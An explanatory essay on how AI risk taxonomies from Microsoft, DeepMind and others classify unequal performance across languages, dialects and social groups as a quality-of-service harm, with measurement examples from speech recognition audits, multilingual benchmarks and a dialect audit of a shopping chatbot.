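# Unequal performance across languages and social groups as a quality-of-service harm in AI risk taxonomies

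## What a quality-of-service harm is

AI systems often work better for some people than for others, and researchers and companies call the harm to those served less well a *quality-of-service harm*. It can occur even when a system doesn't deny anyone a loan or insult anyone. For example, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, a model that listens to speech and answers aloud, got 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions right when it heard General American voices and 88.1% when it heard Mandarin-accented ones, according to *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), an audit of speech models. At those rates, a person with a Mandarin accent would get a wrong answer nearly twice as often as a General American speaker.

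The term comes from risk taxonomies. A risk taxonomy lists the ways AI systems can do harm, grouped into categories, and organizations use it mainly to decide what to look for. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes the company's own taxonomy as a central catalog of dozens of risks that supports the risk assessments its teams must carry out. A harm missing from a taxonomy can easily go untested, and a harm's category affects which measurements and remedies people choose. Unequal performance appears in several taxonomies, including DeepMind's from 2021 ("lower performance for some languages and social groups") and one from 2023 by Renee Shelby and colleagues, which divides the harm into sub-types. Microsoft's 2020 account predates both.

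### The two older categories

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach proposed sorting the harms of biased machine learning into two kinds. An *allocation harm* happens when a system unfairly gives or withholds opportunities, resources or information. A *representational harm* happens when a system stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group, whether or not anyone loses something tangible. They argued that machine learning researchers had largely focused on allocation harms and neglected representational ones.

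Some harms fit neither category well. Suppose a dictation program garbles every third word from one speaker and every fifth from another. Both have the same program at the same price, so it is hard to say what anyone withheld from the first speaker. Nor does the program depict her group. One could stretch either category to cover her, since working dictation is a resource of sorts, and a person whom machines constantly mishear may well conclude that the makers did not have her in mind. But if every worse product counts as a withheld resource, "allocation harm" loses its usefulness as a term for decisions about jobs, loans and benefits.

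### Microsoft's definition

Microsoft set out the missing kind of harm in *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper by Sarah Bird, Miroslav Dudík, Wallach and Kathleen Walker that introduced a free software toolkit for checking models for unfairness. *Fairlearn* defines unfairness by a system's effects on people rather than by its causes, because the causes tend to mix and make one another worse. A system may fail a group because its training data reflect social prejudice, because the data contain too few examples of that group, or because the interface's designers overlooked the group's needs. Under this definition, a developer cannot prove a system fair by showing that nobody involved was prejudiced.

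The white paper gives five types of harm, each with an example:

- Allocation: a résumé screener that learned from the tech industry's existing staff may withhold jobs from women.
- Quality of service: a face recognition system does not consistently recognize people with particular skin tones, and so serves those users worse.
- Stereotyping: a translation system turns a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "She is a nurse."
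- Denigration: a chatbot picks up hate speech from malicious users.
- Over- or underrepresentation: an image search for "chief executive officer" returns mostly men.

The last three types divide up what the 2017 scheme called representational harm, so the new type is quality of service. The types can overlap, and one system may cause several kinds of harm at once. Microsoft adds that even fairly mild harms can become very burdensome as they accumulate. Accumulation matters more for quality-of-service harms than for most, since a single misheard word is trivial.

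*Fairness in Machine Learning*, a chapter of Fairlearn's user guide, distinguishes quality-of-service harms from allocation harms by stating that unequal service can do harm "even if no opportunities, resources, or information are extended or withheld." Its examples are face recognition, document search and product recommendation. Document search is harder to classify, because someone whose searches keep missing the relevant papers has gone without information, and withholding information counts as an allocation harm. The types may overlap, so this is not a contradiction, but it means that nobody can assign a system to one type or the other by looking at the software alone.

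According to the same chapter, the toolkit is best suited to allocation and quality-of-service harms because they are the easiest to measure. That is a good reason to build software for them, but not a good reason to think they are worse than stereotyping.

### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft (2022) made the category an engineering requirement in version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, the rules its product teams follow. Under goal F1, "Quality of service," a team first identifies the demographic groups at risk of worse service, given how and where people will use the product. It must consider combinations of traits as well as single ones, so older women, for example, can count as a group. The team then checks its data for each group and collects more where it is lacking. For every performance metric, the team records any minimum level that all groups must reach and the largest absolute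 or relative difference between groups that it will accept. The Standard doesn't set these figures, so each team chooses its own. If the system misses a target, the team reconsiders the training data, the algorithm and other parts of the design, and it must tell customers which groups may still get worse results.

The neighboring goal F2 covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. It calls for a maximum difference between groups but no minimum level. A minimum makes less sense for lending than for speech recognition, because there is no obvious share of applicants that a lender should approve, while a speech recognizer that fails every group equally is still inadequate. For stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs (goal F3), the Standard calls for an evaluation plan but sets neither a minimum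 level nor a maximum difference.

The 2020 definition set causes aside, but Goal F1 takes them into account. It applies only to differences that Microsoft could remedy by building the system differently, and a team may record "justifiable factors" that account for a remaining gap. Microsoft's example is background noise in speech recognition. This exception needs care, because noise may be the reason some groups get worse service. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that some groups are more likely than others to record in noise or on poor equipment, and they cite people of low socioeconomic status in one widely used set of recordings.

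Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. According to the company's 2026 report, the new version has one chapter on developing AI and another on deploying it, with core requirements for every model, platform service and application and extra ones for particular scenarios, such as AI agents. The 2022 wording therefore shows how Microsoft first defined the duty, but it may no longer bind the company's teams. The report also gives languages more prominence than the 2022 goal, which mentions only demographic groups. For example, it lists PazaBench, a ranking of speech recognizers that began with 39 African languages.

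### Measuring the gap

The basic procedure is to compute a measure of performance separately for each group and compare the results. If the measure is an error rate, three numbers summarize the comparison: the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, the ratio of the highest to the lowest, and the highest rate, which is that of the worst-served group.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, provide a well-known case. They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers from five places in the United States through speech-to-text systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They took 2,141 snippets from each group, 19.8 hours in all, and matched them on the speaker's age and gender and on length. Their measure was the word error rate, which compares the machine's transcript with a human one:

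WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words the machine substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. The average error rate over the five systems was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The difference is 0.16, or 16 more errors per hundred words. The ratio is 0.35/0.19, about 1.8, and the worst group's error rate is 0.35. Microsoft's system was the most accurate overall and Apple's the least, yet Black speakers had a higher error rate with Microsoft's (0.27) than white speakers had with Apple's (0.23).

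Average error rates can understate the harm to users. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of the Black speakers' snippets had useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers', a ratio of about 14. The disparity also depends on which groups are compared. Splitting the sample by gender as well as race raises the ratio of error rates from 1.8 to 2.4, with Black men at 0.41 and white women at 0.17.

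Koenecke and colleagues found a gap just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the cause is the part of the software that handles sound rather than vocabulary or grammar. But all the Black speakers came from one archive of recordings and all the white speakers from another, made in a different part of the country, so region or recording conditions could explain some of the gap.

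Those figures are now out of date. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine newer or still widely used models, all free to download, on Fair-Speech, a collection from Meta of about 26,000 short recordings by US English speakers. Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. The table shows the word error rates, in percent, for four of them.

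| Model | Lowest group rate | Black speakers' rate | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3 (white) | 41.6 | 15.3 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 3.3 (Asian) | 10.2 | 6.9 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 (white) | 8.5 | 5.7 | 3.03 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 5.3 (Pacific Islander) | 12.1 | 6.8 | 2.28 |

Wav2Vec2, the oldest of the four designs, looks fairest by the ratio alone, but it gets two words in five wrong for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity." A milder form of the problem appears when comparing the two newest designs, since Granite has a better ratio than Qwen3 but Qwen3 makes fewer errors for Black speakers. Whisper's error rates for Black and white speakers are nearly equal (10.2 and 9.4, a difference within the margin of error), and its high ratio comes from its low error rate for Asian speakers. Ginjala and colleagues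 recommend publishing every group's error rate alongside any relative measure, and there seems to be no good reason not to.

The difference between these numbers and the 2020 ones isn't a valid measure of progress, because the earlier study used free conversation in interviews, while Fair-Speech consists of prompted speech, which is easier to transcribe.

A raw gap between groups may also reflect who is in the sample. In Fair-Speech, men have about twice the error rate of women, and speakers aged 31 to 45 have higher error rates than both younger and older speakers. Herron and colleagues reran the comparison with three models, matching speakers on every other recorded trait, and both differences disappeared. The disadvantage of Black speakers remained across the combinations of age, gender, first language and social background. This is stronger evidence than the raw gap, but it may not isolate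 the effect of voice. Ginjala's team describes the Fair-Speech speakers as all reading the same sentences, while Herron's says that they spoke commands and did not read. If the wording varied, it could account for some of the gap.

Finer comparisons also require more speakers. Herron and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of 0.10 in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per group, assuming typical variation between speakers. Collecting more recordings from the same few speakers does not make up for having too few speakers. Each trait that a researcher adds to the definition of a group also leaves fewer speakers in it.

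The same performance gap can be reported in several ways, so a company could easily choose the one that makes it look smallest. For gpt-realtime-2, the same answers give a gap of 5.7 percentage points, a ratio of error rates of 1.9 (11.9% to 6.2%), or a ratio of accuracy rates of 1.06 (93.8% to 88.1%). The 2022 Standard does not settle which measure to use, because it lets teams state the gap in absolute or relative terms.

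### Three cases

If a laptop's face recognition often fails for people with dark skin, an owner with dark skin may have to type a password instead. She still gets into her laptop every time, a few seconds late and perhaps annoyed. The clause in Fairlearn's guide covers this situation, where she gets worse service but nothing is withheld from her.

If a benefits office used the same software to check claimants' faces before paying them, a claimant whom the camera did not recognize would go without money, at least until a clerk stepped in. The failure would then be an allocation harm as well as a quality-of-service harm. Social welfare is one of the fields listed in Microsoft's 2022 allocation goal. The error rates for each group could be the same in the benefits office as on the laptop, so an auditor who had only those rates could not tell the two cases apart.

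In the last case, by contrast, a bank's model predicts who will repay a loan with equal accuracy for two groups of 100 applicants. In group A 80 people would repay, and in group B 50 would. In each group the model refuses five people who would have repaid and approves five who will default. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups, so by that measure there is no service gap. Yet it approves 80 people in group A and 50 in group B. This 30-point gap violates *demographic parity*, which requires equal approval rates and which Fairlearn pairs with allocation harm. Whether the refusals are unfair depends on facts outside the model, such as why fewer people in group B could repay, so this is at most a possible allocation harm.

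Whether the model shows a service gap depends on the measure. Among people who would have repaid, it wrongly refuses 5 out of 80 in group A (about 6%) and 5 out of 50 in group B (10%), so reliable borrowers in group B get worse service. The *equal opportunity* test makes this comparison, looking only at people who should be approved, and Fairlearn recommends it as a diagnostic for both kinds of harm.

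## How DeepMind's taxonomy classed lower performance

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, classed unequal performance under discrimination, whereas Microsoft gave it a category of its own. DeepMind's taxonomy, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, December 2021), describes 21 risks in six areas. It covers language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. "Lower performance for some languages and social groups" is one of four risks in the area "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity," along with stereotypes and unfair discrimination, exclusionary norms, and toxic language. The team marked each risk as observed or anticipated, and marked this one as observed.

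The 2021 report and the shorter 2022 version both rely on the older division into allocation and representational harms, and neither uses the term "quality-of-service harm."

### What the entry covers

The entry opens with an invented example in which a user asks in Czech whether dolphins are fish or mammals, and the model replies that it does not know. When the user asks in English, the model answers that dolphins are mammals and breathe through lungs. Microsoft's category describes this situation, in which the Czech speaker gets less out of the model.

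Weidinger and colleagues distinguish language used "by" a group from language "about" it. A model has a "by" gap if it handles French better than Swahili, and an "about" gap if it knows American history better than Kurdish history. A Kurdish student who writes perfect English may still get poor answers about Kurdish history, but so may an American who asks the same questions. An "about" gap fits the idea of a quality-of-service harm only loosely, because it affects anyone who asks about the group, including outsiders. It is also harder to measure. A researcher can ask the same question in French and in Swahili, but a question about Kurdish history has no exact American counterpart, so one set of questions may be harder than the other.

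Performance can also vary within a language, for example with dialect, slang, social class, education, age, or a speech impairment. The report points out that anti-discrimination law in most countries protects specific traits, such as race, religion and disability in the United States, but typically not social class or education. If a system works badly for someone because she writes like a person who left school early, she may have no legal claim even when this harms her.

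One workaround is to translate a question into English, let the model answer in English, and translate the answer back. Weidinger and colleagues warn that a term can stand for different concepts in different languages, so the answer may fit the user's situation poorly. If a tenant in Prague asks about her rights and the model draws on mostly American text, she could get an answer in good Czech that describes American law. The fluent Czech would make the error harder to notice.

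Users can unintentionally hide a performance gap by switching to a language or dialect the system handles better (code-switching). The developer then sees competent English prompts and no complaints. Drawing on research with users in India, the DeepMind team recommends asking people how they change their wording to get a useful answer, not only whether they can get one.

### The 2022 version

The team presented a shorter version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2022. It keeps the 21 risks and six areas but renames the first area "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion." It cuts the entry on lower performance to a few paragraphs, rearranged into a description, evidence, and ways to reduce the risk, and omits the passages on dolphins, the legal gap and the translation workaround.

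Both versions attribute the gap largely to missing training data and give the example of Javanese. More than 80 million people speak it, yet nobody had made a systematic effort to build labeled training data for it. This is partly because companies have less reason to pay for such data when the speakers can also use a product in English.

The 2021 report had suggested that the design of language models might suit English better than other languages. The 2022 version identifies a specific cause, *tokenization*, the step that cuts text into the short pieces (tokens) that a model processes. Tokenization can put languages with complex word forms at a disadvantage. Turkish, for example, expresses "from our houses" in one word, *evlerimizden*. A tokenizer built mainly on English text may split such a word into fragments that have little to do with its grammar, which makes the word harder for the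 model to interpret. More Turkish training data would not fully solve this if the tokenizer stayed the same.

The team's wording on discrimination was milder in 2022 than in 2021. They first called unequal performance "a form of discrimination," but later wrote that "unfair treatment can also emerge" from it. They also first described the worse-served groups as "typically" ones with a history of oppression, and later claimed only that underrepresentation in the data "often" affects marginalized communities most. Some of this may come from shortening the text, but the milder claims are easier to defend.

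### Is it discrimination?

Both versions define discrimination, in the sense that matters here, as unjust differential treatment, typically of historically marginalized groups. A performance gap is a difference in treatment, so the argument has to show that it is unjust. The team never sets the argument out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. The groups that language models serve worse are mostly groups that society has already marginalized.
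2. Language models bring large benefits, or help decide who gets resources and essential services.
3. Therefore, worse performance for these groups deepens an existing injustice.

The claim about marginalized groups is convincing for dialects. African American English is the report's main case, and the speech recognition results of Koenecke and colleagues also support the claim. It is weaker for languages. Among the report's own examples, Czech speakers are the majority in their country and run its government, and the Javanese are the largest ethnic group in Indonesia. These languages lack digital text, or companies willing to pay for it. Speakers of many languages are marginal in the world economy or on the internet. But if "marginalized" comes to mean "poorly represented in the training data," the claim is true by definition and no longer supports a charge of injustice.

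The claim about benefits is an assumption. Weidinger and colleagues state that they do not analyze the benefits of language models, and their entry refers to cases "where great benefits are anticipated." The assumption was reasonable in 2021, when few people used these models, but it affects how to read the label "observed." Most of the evidence in the entry consists of error rates and test scores. The main exception is a study of educational technology, which they cite as showing worse outcomes for students who had to adjust their language. They therefore mostly inferred the harm from differences in performance that researchers had observed.

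The premise is more plausible when a model helps to allocate resources or provide essential services. But in those cases, as with the benefits office's face recognition, poor service also causes an allocation harm, so the argument for calling it discrimination no longer depends on the quality of service.

Suppose a model helps Czech speakers a little and English speakers a lot. Nobody is worse off, but the gap between the two groups grows. That gap is unjust only if it is objectionable in itself or leads to further loss, for example because the two groups compete for the same jobs. Both conditions are plausible for speakers of African American English in the United States. Czech speakers compete less directly with English speakers, though they certainly do compete in international business and science.

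"Discrimination" is therefore a good label for many dialect gaps and some language gaps, but it is too strong for the whole entry.

### Unjust speech and missing data

The 2021 report's overview table gives a mechanism for each risk area. It attributes the risks of discrimination, exclusion and toxicity to the model accurately reflecting natural speech, including its unjust and toxic tendencies. This explains stereotypes and slurs well, but it does not explain the failure to answer the Czech question about dolphins, since a model that accurately reflected Czech would have answered it. The mismatch is clearer in the 2022 table, which adds uneven performance to this area's list of harms but narrows the mechanism to the accurate reflection of "unjust, toxic, and oppressive speech."

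The two causes call for opposite remedies. Developers can remove hateful text from the training data, but if there is too little Czech, they have to add some. The 2021 report directs readers who have only one minute to its overview table, which would give them the wrong cause for this risk. The abstract more accurately attributes the risk to training data that include harmful language and also overrepresent some social identities.

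The best defense of the grouping is that the four risks harm the same people, whatever the mechanism, but this only partly explains the taxonomy. The table does list the unjust treatment of marginalized groups among the area's harms, and an organization that wants to know how its model affects Black Americans has good reason to look at stereotypes, slurs and error rates together. But toxic language includes profanity and threats, which can hurt anyone, and the report puts unequal access to the benefits of language models in a different area, although unequal access also mostly affects disadvantaged people. The mechanism stated for that other area, applications that benefit some groups more than others, describes the Czech case better.

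Within the discrimination area, Weidinger and colleagues separate lower performance from *exclusionary norms*, their name for language that treats some people as outside the normal categories. One example is defining a family as a married man and woman with children. Another is software that determines a person's gender from a photograph and allows only two answers. If this software misclassifies women more often than men, that is lower performance, which better accuracy would fix. Better accuracy would not help nonbinary people, because the software leaves out their category and neither answer could be right for them.

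The distinction between exclusionary norms and lower performance is harder to apply to gaps in what a model has learned about a group or place. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, often gave a common name such as "America" when the correct answer was a rare one, such as the Namibian town of Keetmanshoop. Weidinger and colleagues cited this in 2022 as evidence of exclusionary norms. But nothing in the model's design ruled out the correct answer. The model had learned less about Namibia, which seems like lower performance.

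### The gap in 2026

The language evidence in both versions comes from the era of GPT-3, and a leading model today would answer the dolphin question correctly. The gap between languages has shrunk most in leading models. On one test in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in languages with little digital text ("low-resource" languages). Its scores for summarizing articles were almost equal, at 37.4 and 36.2. Smaller models that anyone can download did much worse. On the benchmark's translation measure, which counts errors, the best models scored 3.5 in low-resource languages, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.8. Similarly, in *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents, large open models matched closed ones in higher-resource languages but trailed them in lower-resource ones.

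Averages over low-resource languages conceal large differences. *M-GATE* (2026) includes difficult translation tasks in ten languages that it places in the same tier. The table gives the scores for four of these languages, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Maltese | Tigrinya | Quechua | Fijian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
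| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models improved a great deal in the three weaker languages, and all three companies have since released newer ones. Quechua has millions of speakers and Maltese only about half a million, so the number of speakers does not explain the order. A likelier reason is that Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which produces a steady supply of translated documents. No comparable institution has supported Quechua speakers, and they have long faced discrimination in the Andes, so the argument from marginalization applies better to them than to Czech speakers.

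The size of a model's gap between languages also shows little about how good the model is. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compares English with 16 other languages. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest English score but also the largest gap (0.101), while GPT-5.6 Terra had the smallest (0.062). The gap generally widened as digital resources became scarcer. However, languages with fewer resources also tend to differ in other ways, such as their writing system and how efficiently the tokenizer handles them, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of missing data.

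Recent work has added a cause that the DeepMind entry does not mention, *post-training*. In this stage, a developer takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further, mostly in high-resource languages, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested how post-training affects grammar in 101 languages, using six families of freely downloadable models. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and the same sentence with "act." A model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

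The table shows their average accuracy, in percent, for the largest model in each family. The last column shows the drop divided by the distance between the original score and 50%.

| Web text in the language (tokens) | Languages | Before post-training | After | Drop (points) | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.85 | 94.51 | 3.34 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.86 | 89.94 | 3.92 | 9% |
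| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.21 | 79.00 | 4.21 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.31 | 62.53 | 2.78 | 18% |

The models lost the fewest points in the languages with the least text, but they had little ability in these languages to begin with and lost a larger share of it. Among sentence pairs on which the original model had been equally confident, Chen and Jumelet found that the odds of post-training turning a correct choice into a wrong one were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest group as in the highest. This figure leaves out wrong choices that became right, which are probably common where a model is close to guessing.

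Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because the original models were given plain sentences and the post-trained ones were given them in chat format. Gemma 4, which lost the most, did better after post-training when the researchers asked it which sentence was correct (82% against 76%), so it still had some of the grammar it seemed to have lost. The study also covers only grammatical agreement, and the lowest group includes Gothic, which has no living speakers for a low score to harm.

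Even so, the result weakens the idea that missing text is the whole explanation. The loss varied widely between model families, from 1.4% of above-chance accuracy for TinyAya, which its makers designed for many languages, to 30.9% for Gemma 4. A large loss is evidently avoidable, but developers don't disclose enough about their post-training to show what made the difference.

### Later names for the category

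DeepMind researchers moved away from the 2021 label in 2022, when *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, by Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, added *capability fairness* to the usual pair of representational and allocation harms. A model has capability fairness when its performance is "equal, or justifiably different, across groups." This is close to Microsoft's quality-of-service category, which also allows for justified differences. The team said they added it because researchers rarely measure how a model's text affects people in the real world, while performance gaps are easier to test and may predict later harm.

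They then classified 17 existing benchmarks. Seven measured capability fairness, five using text about a group and two using text in African American English. None measured allocation harm. All 17 were in English, so they could not have detected the Czech problem.

Other researchers have done the opposite. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), work on generative AI often classes quality of service as a representational harm, together with stereotyping and denigration. This shortens the list of harms but makes it harder to see cases like the dolphin question, in which the model gives a poor answer without depicting Czech speakers.

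DeepMind's next taxonomy, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), keeps a separate entry called "unfair capability distribution." It covers a model that performs worse for some groups "in a way that harms the worse-off group," for example by giving a worse answer to a prompt in a language other than English. The 2021 entry had treated the performance gap itself as the observed risk, but under the 2023 definition an evaluator who has measured a gap must still find out whether it causes harm.

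## When a performance gap becomes a harm

To tell whether a performance gap harms anyone, an evaluator needs to know what the harm would look like. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms it found into five types: representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal (such as stalking and loss of privacy) and societal (such as misinformation and environmental damage).

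Shelby and colleagues trace quality-of-service harms to developers who optimize a system for "particular imagined users." A team that pictures its customer as a General American speaker in a quiet office will record and test such people, then ship a product that passes its tests. DeepMind's explanation was mostly about missing training data, and the data for a group may be missing because nobody on the team thought of its members as customers.

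The review defines harms in general as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's use. By this definition, a performance gap is only evidence of harm, because an error rate is not an experience. The review defines quality-of-service harms more loosely, as occurring when a system performs disproportionately badly for groups that differ in, for example, disability, ethnicity, gender identity or race. Taken literally, this makes every such gap a harm. The review's three sub-types fit the stricter definition better, because each describes something that happens to a person.

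### Alienation, labor and loss

*Alienation* is the annoyance, disappointment or anger people feel when they use a system that does not recognize people like them. One user of voice technology said that "it doesn't feel inclusive when I have to change how I speak." *Increased labor* is the extra time or effort that members of a group spend to make a system work as well for them as for others. Another user said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response." *Service or benefit loss* is whatever they still fail to get despite that effort. This loss can also affect people who don't use the system. In a third comment, a user said the technology "conveyed the opposite message than what I had originally intended," which took up a lot of someone else's time.

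A user can suffer one of these harms without the others. For example, someone who code-switches to be understood may get a perfect transcript but has still done extra work. Shelby and colleagues cite the speech recognition error rates that Koenecke and colleagues measured as evidence of increased labor, but those rates don't measure users' effort. A researcher would have to count or time users' attempts to do that.

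The review also lists alienation as a representational harm, but there the term refers to a system ignoring how someone's membership in a group matters to what an image shows. If a program labels a photograph of a civil rights march "crowd, street, daytime," someone who sees the label may feel that the people in the picture, and their reasons for marching, do not count. This can happen even if she never used the program and it labels everyone's photographs equally well by the usual measures. Quality-of-service alienation, by contrast, comes from using a system that works badly for the user. The boundary is not firm, though. Shelby and colleagues also classify the feelings of content creators whose topics a moderation algorithm hides as quality-of-service alienation, but this could just as well be a representational harm.

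All three users' comments come from a single earlier study of speech recognition, and most of the review's other evidence on these sub-types also concerns voice technology. A speaker can see a dictation program's mistakes on the screen, but a chatbot user may not notice a worse answer because she never sees the answer someone else got. The Czech tenant who receives fluent advice based on American law feels no alienation and does no extra work, at least until she acts on it. She has still lost something, so service loss has to include losses that the user does not perceive, which stretches the idea of a "lived experience."

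### Do speakers of a language count?

The review's list of group traits does not include language, although the words "such as" allow for it. One reason to leave it out is that people can belong to several language groups and switch between them, whereas they cannot change their skin tone to make a camera work better for them. A bilingual Czech speaker, for example, can get better service by asking in English.

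One reason to count performance gaps between languages as harms is that people don't choose their first language, and learning another takes years. It is also hard to justify counting gaps between dialects but not gaps between languages. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the distinction between a dialect and a language is political and social. It would be odd if poor service to a dialect's speakers stopped counting as a harm once a government recognized the dialect as a language.

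Speakers of a language should therefore count, but their ability to switch languages changes how an auditor should measure the gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 75% in Czech. Of 100 Czech speakers, 60 know English well enough to use it with the model, and do. If English works as well for them as for native speakers, the group gets correct answers 84% of the time (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 75). The gap is 15 points between the languages but only 6 points between the groups of people. The 6-point gap is based on an average, so it doesn't show that the 40 people who could not switch still get correct answers only 75% of the time. It also leaves out the effort that switching took for the other 60. An auditor therefore needs to know which languages people can use comfortably as well as which one they typed in.

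English probably works less well for people who switch to it than for fluent writers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how a writer's fluency affects chatbots' answers. They took Chinese prompts that people had sent to chatbots for writing tasks, such as drafting a message or a summary, and had a language model translate each into English at different skill levels. The levels ranged from 1 to 4 on content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation). This produced 190,911 English variants. Thirty-four models, all free to download, answered a sample of 5,000, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

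Among the prompt dimensions that the team kept in its analysis, each one-point rise was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality. Answers from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. If the effect is the same at every step, moving from the lowest to the highest level of the most influential dimension corresponds to a 0.42-point difference, as much as a hundredfold difference in model size.

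Part of this effect may come from the prompts rather than the models. "Content" covers how relevant and well developed the ideas in a prompt are, and a vague request tends to get a vague answer in any language. But mechanics also had one of the larger effects, even though a missing comma seldom changes what someone is asking for.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to match the prompt's organization and vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with an email because her English is weak may therefore get one that is correct but poorly organized. She is also less likely than a fluent writer to notice the problem. If she does notice, she can ask again, but Zhou and colleagues count the extra turns themselves as a burden, similar to increased labor.

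The evidence is limited because a model wrote the imperfect English, all of it translated from Chinese, and real learners may make different mistakes. The automatic grades also correlated only moderately (0.55) with human judges' grades.

### Dialect in a shopping chatbot

Harvey and colleagues looked for quality-of-service harms in a finished product, Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus. They started with questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask. Along with the standard American version of each question, they used versions in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English, produced by Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. They then made each version less formal in steps by removing capital letters, removing punctuation and adding typos. They entered the resulting 720 prompts, 30 for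 each combination of dialect and formality, into Amazon's app by hand.

On a jacket's product page, Rufus answered "is this jacket machine washable?" with the fabric and washing instructions. It answered "this here jacket machine washable?" with links to other jackets.

The researchers counted a response as *unsure* if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked access to some information. They counted it as *incorrect* if it contained a factual error or, for a question about a specific product, did not point to the relevant text on the page. Questions in Indian and Singaporean English got significantly more unsure responses than those in standard American English, and questions in Indian, Singaporean, and African American English got significantly more incorrect ones.

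Much of the trouble came from omitting the verb "to be," which is common in African American and Singaporean English. For questions about a specific product, Rufus was wrong 6% of the time when the verb was present (6 of 108 prompts) and 69% of the time when it was missing (25 of 36). In those 25 cases, it searched for other products instead of answering the question. A failure this specific should be fairly easy to fix by training on sentences that omit the verb.

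Typos widened the gap. Rufus recovered the meaning of a misspelled question less often in the other dialects than in standard English, and the difference was significant for Singaporean English. Rufus could also take a misspelling literally. When a typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs," it replied that they were known for their vintage look.

These scores are closer to harm than a word error rate is, because they record whether Rufus returned what was asked for. But the audit involved no real shoppers. A shopper whom Rufus sends to the wrong jackets can rephrase the question or read the product page, and the audit did not measure how often people do either or how much it bothers them.

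Using software to generate the dialect prompts also limits the findings. Multi-VALUE changes grammar and some features of pronunciation but not vocabulary, and it applies many more rules to some dialects than to others. Many of the Chicano English prompts were identical to the standard ones, so the lack of a significant difference for that dialect means little. Some Appalachian prompts had so many changes that the researchers replaced them. It is also unclear how many people type to a shopping chatbot as they speak at home. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of bias against text in African American English, a narrower claim than one of bias against Black Americans.

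### A weaker model but no worse answers

Some services save money by *routing* queries. A program estimates each query's difficulty, often from its length, and sends easy queries to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. Koul (2026) shows in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* that this puts speakers of some dialects and English learners at a disadvantage. A speaker of African American English may write "when the show air" for "when did the show air," and learners often drop articles and prepositions. These omissions shorten the query, so the program rates it as easier.

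Koul built a router with three tiers and gave it 37,704 sentences by English learners, each paired with a corrected version. The learner's version went to a weaker tier than the correction in 1,272 cases and to a stronger one in 474. The bias was clear but rarely changed the tier, which was the same for both versions in about 95% of pairs. The bias was more common in 279 factual questions that Koul converted into African American English and Indian English with Multi-VALUE. The router moved 68 of the African American English versions to a weaker tier and 42 to a stronger one. For Indian English, it moved 101 to a weaker tier and 34 to a stronger one.

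The routing had no significant effect on accuracy. In African American English, 43.0% of answers were correct with the tiers the router chose, and 42.3% would have been correct with the tiers it chose for the standard English versions. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. The models themselves did perform unequally. The strongest, a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, answered 60.2% of the questions correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English.

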